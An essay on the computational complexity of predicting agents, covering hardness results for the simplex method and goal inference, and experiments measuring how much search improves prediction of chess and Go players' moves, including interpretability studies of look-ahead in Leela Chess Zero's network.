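Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most theorists think these classes differ, but nobody has proved that any two of them do, not even P and PSPACE. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons for believing that P ≠ NP: many people have tried and failed to find fast algorithms for NP-complete problems, and a fast algorithm for one of them would solve everything in NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP in November 2026. Researchers had regarded the analogue as a "warmup" since the late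 1970s, but the original question is still open. When theorists call a problem intractable, they usually mean it is intractable unless two of these classes are equal.

### One best answer

Suppose a driver has to visit 20 shops and finish at home, and she always chooses the shortest route. If only one route is shortest, predicting her route is the same problem as finding the shortest one, so a fast method for either would solve both quickly.

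Predicting only her first stop is hardly any easier than predicting her whole tour. Someone with a reliable predictor of first stops could use it to find where she will go from the depot, cross that shop off the list, and then find where she would go next if she started there. After 20 predictions they would have the whole tour. The same method works on a language model that predicts a perfect optimiser's answer one token at a time, because its top-ranked tokens would together form the answer.

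This equivalence requires a perfect agent and a predictor that is right about every list of shops.

### Several best answers

Now suppose the driver has one shop to reach, and the north road and the south road both take 12 minutes. Either road gets her there as fast as possible, but the predictor has to say which one she will take. If it knows nothing about how she chooses between them, it can do no better than assign each road a 50% probability, and further planning won't improve on that. If she follows a satnav that keeps the first of several equally fast routes it finds, the predictor needs to know which road the satnav examines first.

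When a problem has several best answers, which one an algorithm returns can depend on everything it did along the way. Disser and Skutella (2018), in *The Simplex Algorithm is NP-mighty*, point out that predicting which one it returns may then be harder than finding a best answer. Fearnley and Savani (2014), in *The Complexity of the Simplex Method*, proved a case of this for the simplex method, a standard optimisation algorithm.

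The simplex method solves linear programs, such as deciding how many loaves and cakes a bakery should make from limited flour and oven time. The possible combinations form a shape with flat sides, and if a best combination exists, at least one lies at a corner. The method starts at one corner and keeps moving to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbouring corner is better. Often several moves would help, so it needs a rule for choosing one. Dantzig's rule, named after the method's inventor, George Dantzig, increases whichever quantity would improve the result most per unit.

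Fearnley and Savani worked mainly with an equivalent method for Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is a set of states with actions available in each, where every action has a reward and fixed probabilities of leading to other states. A policy here picks one action for each state. The method starts with any policy and calculates how appealing each alternative action is:

appeal of action a in state s = r(a) + Σ p(s′ | a) × V(s′) − V(s)

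Here r(a) is the action's immediate reward, and V is the value of a state under the current policy. Suppose a state has a value of 5. An action with a reward of 1 that leads to a state with a value of 7 has an appeal of 1 + 7 − 5 = 3, while one with no reward that leads to a state with a value of 6 has an appeal of 0 + 6 − 5 = 1. Dantzig's rule switches to the action with the highest appeal, recalculates the values and repeats until no action has a positive appeal, at which point the policy is optimal.

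Other algorithms can find an optimal policy in polynomial time. But Fearnley and Savani proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether Dantzig's rule, run from a given start, reaches an optimal policy that includes a given action. They proved the same for the solution that the simplex method reaches in a linear program.

Their proof makes the method run a computer. It starts from a problem already known to be PSPACE-complete: take a circuit that turns one string of n bits into another, feed its output back in until it has run 2^n times, and ask whether a certain bit of the result is 0. For n = 100, that is about 10^30 runs. Fearnley and Savani convert the circuit into a decision process as follows:

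1. They build two copies of the circuit out of small groups of states. The actions the current policy picks in these states represent the bits.
2. They add a clock, another group of states, based on an earlier example that forces Dantzig's rule to take exponentially many steps.
3. While one copy of the circuit computes its output, the other copies that output into its own inputs. At each tick of the clock they swap roles.
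4. After 2^n − 1 ticks, the policy contains the final result. One more group of states makes the choice between equally good policies depend on it.

Each step is an ordinary improvement to the policy, but together the steps carry out the whole computation. A fast way to predict where the method ends up would therefore give a fast way to solve every problem in PSPACE.

Fearnley and Savani acknowledge that the difficulty disappears when the optimum is unique. The predictor can then ignore Dantzig's rule and find the optimum by any fast method. Small changes to the numbers might make the optimum unique, for example by making the north road a second faster.

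Their other main theorem doesn't depend on ties. It shows that determining whether Dantzig's rule will ever switch to a certain action on its way to the optimum is also PSPACE-complete. Disser and Skutella had already shown that a similar question is NP-hard. They built a transport network in which the method sends goods along a certain link only if a given list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals. They also showed that predicting how many steps the method will take is NP-hard. So the steps an agent takes to reach an answer can be much harder to predict than the answer itself, which matters for predicting text in which people write out their reasoning.

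Long computations aren't always hard to predict. In *On Simplex Pivoting Rules and Complexity Theory*, Adler, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2014) conjectured that most known rules for the simplex method have unpredictable paths, but found an exception in the shadow vertex rule. This rule starts with an easy problem, gradually changes it into the real one, and tracks the best corner throughout, which can take exponentially many steps. Yet a predictor can find out whether the rule will visit a given corner without following the path, by checking whether that corner is best for some mixture of the two problems.

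These theorems also do not mean that predicting an agent takes more computation than the agent itself uses, because a predictor that knows the agent's program and starting point can run the program. In the cases Fearnley and Savani constructed, prediction is harder than finding an optimum by the fastest available method, but the agent itself would take exponentially many steps. With n = 100, it would never finish in practice, so there would be no answer to predict.

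### When the agent has information the predictor lacks

A predictor may have to do more work than the agent if it receives information in a different order. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, gave an example in his 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list chose the primes first and multiplied them. A language model processes the line from left to right, so it receives the product first and has to predict the primes from it.

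Suppose the author multiplies two primes and writes the product before the factors, so the line is "8,633, 89, 97". A predictor that has seen only 8,633 can try dividing it by each of the 24 primes up to its square root, which is about 93. The last of these is 89. If the predictor instead gives each of the 24 an equal probability, its log loss on the first factor is ln 24, or about 3.18. Once it has seen 89, it can find 97 with a single division. If the author had written the primes first, the predictor would only have had to multiply them.

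When the primes are hundreds of digits long, the author can still multiply them almost instantly, but the predictor's task may be too hard for any computer. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer used the AI model Claude to help factor a 270-digit number in September 2026. A known algorithm could factor much larger numbers in polynomial time, but it needs a quantum computer that nobody has built.

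Nobody has proved that factoring must be slow on ordinary computers. Newsroom America describes unconfirmed rumours of a faster method, and in December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Yudkowsky's argument would work with any operation that is easy to do and hard to undo. His other example was a list of hashes, short codes that a computer can easily calculate from a text, each followed by the text it came from. If P = NP, though, reversing any such operation would take at most polynomial time.

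Yudkowsky concluded that a predictor may need to be more capable than the people it predicts. That is right about these lists of numbers and their factors, but it doesn't show that the predictor must plan. Whoever wrote the list wasn't solving a hard problem, and a predictor that modelled the writer's aims perfectly would still have to factor the number. Trial division does this by testing candidate numbers, whereas planning would mean comparing courses of action.

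Planners can have private information too. The driver may have heard on the radio that the bridge has reopened, or a novelist may have decided on the murderer before writing the first chapter. The predictor then has to reason backwards from what it can see, which can take more work than making the plan did. Unlike the number 8,633, which determines its factors, the first chapter may fit several murderers equally well, and then no amount of work is enough to identify the right one.

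### Forecasts that take less work than the plan

Predicting what a capable agent will achieve can be much easier than predicting how. AI safety researchers associate this idea with Vinge's principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, which concerns relying on a more capable agent without knowing exactly what it will do. In chess, the standard Elo rating system predicts a player's average score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half, from the difference d between that player's rating and the opponent's:

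expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.91. Someone who barely knows the rules can calculate this, even though they couldn't confidently predict the stronger player's moves. The forecast depends on the player's goal, and will be badly wrong if the stronger player is trying to lose. It is also little help in predicting the text of a game record, which is mostly moves.

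Even when predicting moves, a predictor can be partly right without working out the best one. Suppose a grandmaster has 30 legal moves, and an amateur can narrow the choice to three but can't tell which is best. Giving each of the three a probability of one third has a log loss of ln 3, or 1.10, compared with 3.40 for giving all 30 moves an equal chance. Both forecasts could be well calibrated. Telling the three moves apart takes more knowledge or computation, and experiments are needed to measure how much search helps.

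Real agents also have limited computing power, which limits the work a predictor has to do. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 orders in which the driver could visit her 20 shops. If she simply goes to the nearest remaining shop each time, she compares at most 210 distances in total. A predictor that knows her habit can predict her route by making the same comparisons. One that works out the shortest tour does far more computation and will often be wrong, because always going to the nearest shop rarely gives the shortest tour. An agent that stops thinking after a million steps is no harder to predict than a million-step program, provided the predictor knows the program and its inputs. Usually the predictor doesn't know these and has to infer them from the agent's behaviour.

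Training can make each prediction cheaper still. Suppose it costs T to train a shortcut that then costs c per prediction, while planning afresh costs p. The shortcut is cheaper overall once the number of predictions N satisfies

N > T / (p − c)

If training takes a billion units of computation, and each prediction takes 1,000 units by planning but 1 by the shortcut, the shortcut saves as much computation as the training used after about a million predictions. A language model that serves millions of people can make that many very quickly.

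However long a network is trained, its size limits what it can compute. A trained network is in effect a circuit, and Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that circuits of polynomial size could solve NP-complete problems only if the polynomial hierarchy of complexity classes collapsed, which theorists think unlikely. A shortcut of practical size for such a problem will therefore probably fail on some inputs, but it can still be an excellent predictor if those inputs are rare.

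### How hard it is to infer goals

A predictor that uses inverse planning also has to work out what the agent wants. In *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014) studied a version of Baker and colleagues' model where an agent can have several goals at once. They found that identifying the most probable combination of goals is intractable in general.

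One reason is that the number of possible combinations of goals grows exponentially with the number of goals. If an agent has G goals and each could take g values, there are g^G combinations. For example, a shopper's goals might concern what to eat, whom to meet and when to be home. With four possible values each, two goals give 16 combinations, ten give about a million and twenty give about 10^12.

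Blokpoel and colleagues then asked which restrictions would make the problem tractable. The table shows their results, as Zeppi and Blokpoel summarise them.

| What is small | Is goal inference tractable? |
|---|---|
| Observed actions, available actions and number of goals | No |
| Observed actions, available actions and values per goal | No |
| Number of goals and values per goal | Yes |
| Values per goal, with one combination of goals much the likeliest | Yes |

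It isn't enough for the agent to have few options, or for the predictor to have seen only a few actions. The maze experiments were easy in this respect because the alien had one goal with a few possible values. In the fourth case, the agent may have many goals, as long as its behaviour makes them fairly obvious.

All the known tractable cases need a small number of values per goal. Zeppi and Blokpoel looked for something that would keep this number small in everyday life. They considered the theory that imitation, teaching and social norms make people easier to understand by making them more alike. That theory could explain why people have fewer behaviours to choose from and why their actions are less ambiguous, but not why each goal would have only a few possible values. The systems that use a language model to generate a short list of likely goals keep the number small, but may leave out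 the right one.

The difficulty remains even if an approximate answer is enough. In *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, Kwisthout and van Rooij distinguish three meanings of "approximate": an explanation that is nearly as probable as the best one, one that resembles it, or one that is likely to be it. An explanation can fit one meaning but not another. For example, one that is nearly as probable as the best may involve a completely different goal, and so give a different forecast. Most forms of approximation are also intractable in general.

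One method Kwisthout and van Rooij examine is to imagine the unknown circumstances at random many times, find the best explanation each time, and take a majority vote. If one explanation is best in 90% of possible circumstances and a rival is best in the other 10%, a vote of five samples picks the right one about 99% of the time. If the split is 51% to 49%, the vote needs about 13,500 samples to be equally reliable. The number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of unknown circumstances. They show that the method is fast if each variable has few values, the connections between variables are mostly local, and the unknown circumstances rarely change which explanation is best.

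A predictor can sometimes skip the inference, as when it forecasts a pedestrian's next few steps on a crossing.

### Worst cases and typical agents

A proof that a problem is NP-hard or PSPACE-complete concerns the worst case. It implies that no fast algorithm handles every input, unless the complexity classes turn out to be equal, but the hard inputs may never arise in practice. The classic example is the simplex method, which can take exponentially many steps under Dantzig's rule, yet Disser and Skutella describe it as one of the most efficient methods in practice. They mention an explanation by Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng, who measured the method's average performance after small random changes to the input. Fearnley and Savani note that its running time is then polynomial. Real delivery routes have many small irregularities, and they don't contain the circuits and exponentially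 slow clocks built for hardness proofs.

Theoretical results can be just as uninformative in the other direction. In October 2026, OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time, with an algorithm that needs less. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the fastest version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and conditions. No computer could store such an input, so the algorithm doesn't make any real case easier to solve.

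The worst-case theorems are therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to predict a typical agent. People and machines act within seconds or hours, so the computation behind their decisions must fit within that time. If a planning problem is intractable, the agent uses some approximation, and the predictor has to match that approximation, including its mistakes. The harder the problem, the less a predictor gains from assuming that the agent has found the best answer.

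Hardness also doesn't determine which algorithm a predictor uses. A satnav can find the same shortest route by searching outwards from the start, by solving a linear program, or by combining distances it calculated in advance. A complexity result can set a minimum amount of work for all of these methods without singling out any of them. It therefore can't show that planning is the adequate method that needs the least computation, which is the evidence the elimination argument lacks. A heavy workload doesn't imply planning either. A predictor that factored a 600-digit product might do more computation than any chess engine does in a game, without working out the consequences of any action.

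## How much search improves the prediction of chess and Go players

Experiments can measure how much planning helps predict real players, although complexity theory can't show whether planning is the method that requires the least computation. Researchers take a network trained to predict human moves, add a search through possible continuations, and test the network with and without the search on games outside the training data. If strong players calculate before they move, and the network can't reproduce the results of that calculation, search should improve its predictions. Chess and Go suit this method because there are records of huge numbers of games by players of known strength.

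These experiments measure only what explicit search adds to a particular network. A network that already looks ahead internally would gain less from explicit search.

### Search guided by a model of human moves

Many of the chess experiments use Maia or one of its successors. The original Maia, from 2020, is a set of networks, each trained on online games between players in a narrow rating band. Given a position, each network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

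Its developers found that adding search with a standard engine's settings made its predictions much worse. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, got better results by keeping the search closer to human habits. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which works as follows:

1. From the current position, the program picks a move with a formula, then picks a reply the same way, and continues until it reaches a position it hasn't examined.
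2. The network estimates the result from that position.
3. The program adds the estimate to the running average of every move along the path.
4. After 50 such tries, it predicts the move it has tried most often.

At each step, the program picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × τ(a) × √N / (n(a) + 1)

Here Q(a) is the average result of move a so far, τ(a) is the probability the network gives it, N is the number of tries from this position, and n(a) is how many of those tries used move a. The second term is a bonus for moves that people often play but the program has rarely tried, and c sets the size of the bonus.

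Suppose the program has made 16 tries. It has tried a rook move 9 times, with an average result of 0.1, and a queen sacrifice 4 times, with an average of 0.3. The network gives the rook move a probability of 60% and the sacrifice 20%. With c = 1, the two values are

rook move: 0.1 + 1 × 0.6 × 4/10 = 0.34

sacrifice: 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 × 4/5 = 0.46

so the program tries the sacrifice next. With c = 5 they are 1.3 and 1.1, and it returns to the rook move. A high c keeps the search close to what people usually play, while a low c lets it concentrate on the moves that seem to win.

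There is a more general way to describe this restraint. If π(a) is the share of tries that go to each move, the search approximately maximises

Σ π(a) × Q(a) − λ × KL(τ‖π)

The KL divergence, Σ τ(a) × ln(τ(a)/π(a)), measures how far the search's probabilities π have moved from the network's probabilities τ. It is the extra log loss that π would incur if people's moves followed τ. The weight λ is roughly c/√N, so the restraint weakens as the program makes more tries.

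### Small gains that grow with skill

Jacob and colleagues tested five values of c on three Maia networks and on a Go network they trained on professional games. The table shows how often each version's top choice matched the player's move.

| Players | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
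| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

At the best setting, search added 0.2 percentage points for chess players rated 1100, 0.5 for those rated 1500, 1.1 for those rated 1900, and 0.7 for Go professionals. The gain at 1100 is small enough that choosing the best of five settings could explain some of it. With the two weakest restraints, c = 1 and c = 0.5, search did worse than no search in six of eight cases.

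Search also improved the predicted probabilities. To compute log loss, the researchers used smooth probabilities calculated from the formula with λ. Probabilities based directly on the number of tries would be zero for any move the program never tried, and the loss would be infinite if someone played that move. At the best settings, log loss fell by 0.7% for players rated 1500, 1.5% for those rated 1900 and 2.1% for Go professionals.

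The gains also tended to be larger in slower games. For players rated 1900, search added 0.8 points when each player had three minutes for the whole game and 2.2 points when each had fifteen minutes plus fifteen seconds per move, though the second figure is uncertain because there were few games at that speed. We would expect this pattern if players calculate more when they have more time.

Playing Go well is not enough to predict people's moves accurately. The researchers also tested networks of strong amateur to superhuman strength from KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. These networks matched only about 35% to 43% of the professionals' moves.

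Search can still make predictions much less accurate. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the past and added a search with 100 tries and c = 1.5. Average accuracy fell from 45.5% to 26.3%. They attribute this to the search exploring more widely. But by the formula for λ, the restraint on their search was about as strong as in Jacob and colleagues' search at c = 1, which lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Something else probably caused most of the drop, perhaps inaccurate estimates of the game's result.

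### Allie and the moves that decide games

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a model trained on 91 million fast games that predicts both a person's move and how long they would think. Its search makes more tries in positions where a person would think for longer, averaging 50 per position. Search raised overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, and the improvement appeared in games between players rated about 2300 or higher. A search that made 50 tries in every position was equally accurate.

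Search had a much bigger effect on how well Allie played. The researchers tested four versions of Allie and the original Maia in 7,483 online games against people. Three of the Allie versions were designed to match their opponents' strength. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed at a level of 2136 without search, 2318 with a fixed amount of search and 2528 with adaptive search.

These results are compatible because most moves don't decide the game. A predictor that matches nearly every ordinary move but overlooks one capture can have high average accuracy and still lose to the player it imitates. As with the delivery driver's detours, average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a predictor does in the rare cases where planning matters most.

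### Matilda's paired comparison

Matilda provides the clearest evidence that search helps to predict the strongest players. It gets its scores from an independent engine, Stockfish, whereas the search in Jacob and colleagues' method and in Allie relies on estimates from a network trained on human games. Stockfish searches the 16 moves that Maia-3 predicts are most likely, usually to a depth of 14 half-moves. Even for players rated above 3000, the move played is among these 16 moves 99.7% of the time.

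Matilda's small network, which has 1.7 million parameters, learns how much weight to give the scores. It also receives each move's rank and how much worse it is than the best one, and it outputs an adjustment δ for each move. Matilda adds the adjustments to Maia-3's raw scores z and converts the totals into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z_a + δ_a) / Σ exp(z_b + δ_b)

Moves outside the 16 have an adjustment of zero. If Maia-3 gives a sacrifice a probability of 20% and the network adjusts only that move, by 1, its probability rises to about 40%. All the adjustments are zero before training, so Matilda begins with the same predictions as Maia-3.

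To isolate the effect of search, Carlson trained two versions of the small network, only one of which received engine scores. Both started from the same random point and followed the same training schedule, using the same decisions by players rated above 2800. Carlson then repeated the test with scores from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that uses a different kind of search. The table shows how much the scores reduced log loss.

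| Player's rating | With Leela | With Stockfish | Decisions tested (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2800–2900 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 35,500 |
| 2900–3000 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 10,000 |
| Above 3000 | 6.6% | 9.6% | 3,900 |

The version without engine scores improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%, so neither the extra training on strong players' games nor the added network explains much of the gain. Carlson trained each version only once, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, especially above 3000, where there were the fewest decisions.

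Cheating could also distort the result, since engine scores are good at predicting the moves of people who secretly use engines. Carlson removed accounts that the chess site Lichess had labelled as engines or flagged for breaking its rules. Those accounts had produced most of the raw data above 3000. Any cheaters the site missed would still be in the data.

A matching experiment in Go helps with this problem. Carlson used a KataGo network trained to imitate people in place of Maia-3, and an ordinary KataGo search in place of Stockfish. For professional games from 2014 and 2015, search reduced log loss by 1.8%. Those professionals can't have been copying a superhuman program or have learned their moves from one, because no program could yet beat the best players. For games from 2025, the reduction was 2.2%, but the difference could be due to chance.

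For strong amateurs, search made almost no difference. Log loss rose by 0.1% for players ranked 5 or 6 dan and fell by 0.04% for those ranked 7 dan or higher. But the amateur test used a weaker search than the professional one, which may have hidden a small benefit. In the professional games, KataGo searched each of 16 candidate moves separately. In the amateur games, it ran one search shared among 24 candidates and scored only about a third of them.

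### Why the headline gains are harder to interpret

The larger figures for Matilda come from comparing the finished system with Maia-3. Matilda's log loss was about 0.5% lower for players rated 2500 to 2800, 4.3% lower at 2800–2900, 11.9% lower at 2900–3000 and 21.9% lower above 3000. For players above 3000, Matilda gave the move played an average probability of 40%, compared with 31% for Maia-3. These are geometric averages, which correspond to log loss.

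The sudden jump in search's usefulness at 2800 may come from how Carlson used Stockfish, which scored every decision by players above 2800 but only the slower "rapid" games below that rating. Most games between 2500 and 2800 were blitz and had no engine scores, so the small gains there can't show that search is unhelpful for predicting those players. Jacob and colleagues had already found a benefit at 1900.

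The comparison also mixes search with other changes. Maia-3 trained only on blitz games, but about a quarter of the decisions by players rated above 3000 came from rapid games, which Matilda had trained on. On blitz alone, the gain above 3000 was 18.5%. Maia-3 also had little training data for the strongest players, because its training grouped everyone above 2600 together and gave them no more weight than a single lower-rated 100-point band. Some of the 21.9% gain may therefore come from correcting a weakness in Maia-3 that more games by elite players would also fix. The paired comparison avoids these problems because both versions start from Maia-3 and train on the same games.

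### Calculation or useful evidence

One explanation for the gains is that experts calculate, so a predictor has to calculate too if it is to predict their moves well. This would explain why the gains are larger for stronger players and slower games. Strong players also notice problems that Maia-3's predictions don't account for. Carlson looked at positions where Maia-3's top prediction was a mistake that worsened the player's position by at least the value of a pawn. Players rated above 2800 avoided the mistake 69% of the time, compared with a baseline of 35%, and those above 3000 avoided it 83% of the time.

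But the engine's scores could be useful for prediction even if they don't resemble the player's thinking. A teacher with an answer key can predict students' exam answers better than one without it, especially those of the best students, even though the key doesn't show whether students work out their answers or remember them. Similarly, Stockfish's scores identify good moves, which strong players tend to find, whatever their method.

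Research on chess players supports both explanations. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (2025) describes players generating candidate moves, imagining replies and evaluating the results. It also describes the theory that experts remember thousands of arrangements of pieces and the moves that usually go with them. According to Carlson, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters calculate only slightly more than weaker players.

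Even when people calculate, they do it differently from Stockfish. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) notes that researchers believe experts examine far fewer positions than game programs do. Up to a rating of 3000, Stockfish and Leela improved the predictions almost equally, although they search in very different ways. This suggests the predictor benefits from accurate scores, regardless of how an engine produces them.

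Carlson gives more weight to a breakdown by the move the player chose. When players chose Stockfish's top move and Maia-3's choice was a serious mistake, engine scores cut log loss by 41%. When players chose a different move from Stockfish's, the scores made predictions about 4% worse. Carlson considers the 41% the clearest evidence of expert calculation. But any method that raises the probability of the engine's move will predict better when people play that move and worse when they don't, so either explanation would produce this pattern.

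A better test would compare engines' predictions with those of a search designed to resemble a person's. Such models exist for simpler games. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (2023) reports that a planning model describes people's moves well in a version of four-in-a-row. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) uses a similar model of experienced players that searches about five moves deep. If a limited search like this predicted chess experts' moves better than Stockfish's scores did, that would be much stronger evidence that the predictor was reproducing their thinking.

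Matilda uses the results of planning under either explanation of the resemblance, since Stockfish had to search to produce its scores. But the experiments don't establish that a predictor must search. The version without engine scores was a small network attached to a fixed Maia-3, so its failure to match the version with them doesn't show that a larger network, trained on more elite games, would also fail. Monroe and colleagues note that networks trained on a strong engine's evaluations can play at grandmaster level without searching. Scores from such a network might replace Stockfish's, which would make Matilda a case of amortised prediction.

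A predictor can also use most of its search on the positions where it helps most. In a further test, Carlson trained a simple program to estimate, before any search, how much searching each position would help. With half the usual amount of search, Matilda kept 82% of the benefit when positions were chosen using these estimates, compared with 51% without them. Taylor suggested a similar arrangement in 2016, in which a network picks which simulations to run.

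### How much a network predicts without explicit search

Better networks have improved the prediction of ordinary players more than search has. Across players of all strengths, search added 0.2 percentage points to Allie's accuracy. On the same test positions, enlarging Maia-3 from 5 million to 79 million parameters raised its accuracy from 55.4% to 57.1% without search. Even GPT-3.5, a language model that OpenAI did not design for chess, matched 53.7% of the moves.

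Maia-3 also became substantially more accurate when it received the previous seven positions as well as the current one. Under the rules of chess, most of this history is irrelevant to finding the best move, but a player's recent moves can reveal a plan, which a predictor can then use without having to devise it.

Most of the achievable accuracy in predicting even the strongest players comes without explicit search. Guessing evenly among 30 legal moves has a log loss of 3.40. For players above 3000, Maia-3 alone reduces this to 1.17, and the complete Matilda to 0.91. Maia-3 therefore provides about 90% of the total improvement over guessing. These figures don't measure how much of that 90% comes from recognising patterns and how much from look-ahead inside the network.

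## Look-ahead inside networks trained to match a search program

Researchers can look for internal look-ahead directly in Leela Chess Zero, one of the two engines Carlson used to score moves. It combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, the method Jacob and colleagues adapted to predict human moves. For each position, the network outputs a policy over the legal moves and an estimate of the game's result, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*.

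According to Monroe and colleagues, the policy predicts how the search will distribute its choices among the moves. Training minimises the log loss

loss = −Σ π(a) × ln p(a)

where π(a) is the share of the search's tries that began with move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gives it. Suppose a search makes 600 tries, with 420 on a queen sacrifice, 120 on a rook move and 60 on a pawn move. The loss is lowest for a network that gives them 70%, 20% and 10%.

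The network therefore predicts a planner. Its training examples include how the search divided its tries but not the continuations it examined, and the network has to make each prediction in a single pass.

### Finding later moves inside the network

Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. It keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates them in 15 layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information between squares. A move's final score depends only on the numbers for the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network also stores future moves in the numbers for the squares they involve.

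The researchers needed positions that a player couldn't easily solve by appearance alone. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They kept the roughly 22,500 that the full Leela network could solve but a smaller, weaker one couldn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

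To find out whether the network uses the rook move when it chooses the knight move, they used activation patching:

1. They ran the network on the puzzle and recorded the probability of the winning move.
2. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, and ran the network again. They picked changes that greatly affected the full network's choice but barely affected the weaker network's.
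3. They ran the original puzzle once more, but in one layer they replaced the numbers for one square with those from the altered board.
4. They measured how much the probability of the winning move fell.

A large fall means the network needed the information stored on that square in that layer. This is a causal intervention, in which the researchers change an internal state and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

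They measured the fall in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). In layer 10, patching the square where the player's second move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered them by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the first move's landing square mattered most in the last few.

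One attention head, L12H12, often copies information from the second move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the single number that controls this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads connect squares that a particular piece can move between. In puzzles with a longer continuation, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the second move's landing square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, which suggests that the network computes what the piece would do after landing there.

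The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that tests whether information can be read from a network's internal states. It identified the player's second move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. A probe alone can't show that the network uses this information, but the interventions provide evidence that it does.

These results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. The puzzle selection favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent captured the piece the player had just moved, compared with 47% before selection. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

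### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested the same network on lines of up to seven half-moves (four by the player and three by the opponent). The landing square of the player's third move affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. The evidence for the fourth move was weaker. A probe identified its landing square with low accuracy, though better than a probe on a random network. Cruz thinks the fourth move is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

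The network treated different kinds of lines differently. The head L12H12 had its strongest effect when the opponent replied on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved somewhere else. It responded to this pattern both at the start of a line and later, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism for different stages of a line. But L12H12 mattered more in lines ending in checkmate, while another head mattered more in other lines. A general search procedure would handle any legal sequence the same way. Cruz leaves open whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

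Jenner and colleagues had studied only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz also used 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves almost equal probability. Patching the landing square of one move's follow-up often raised the other move's probability. The network therefore seems to represent how both lines continue. It may still score them separately, since the probabilities must add up to 100%, so anything that lowers one move's score raises the other's probability.

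In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found evidence that a newer Leela network scores moves separately. They trained simpler components to imitate each layer, which broke the layer's activity into features that people can often interpret, such as "an enemy rook defends this square". For each position, they identified the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two sets shared only 7% of their combined features. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was below 2%.

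Switching off a feature also had much more effect on later features for the same move than on those for the other move. The network seems to process candidate moves side by side and compare them mainly at the end. This could count as a very simple search, but a tree search also uses the results of earlier tries to decide which line to examine next.

### When the network finds a move and rejects it

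A network can look ahead successfully and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose after each layer by switching off the layers that followed. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the winning move ranked first after an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Nearly half of these "forgotten puzzles" end in checkmate.

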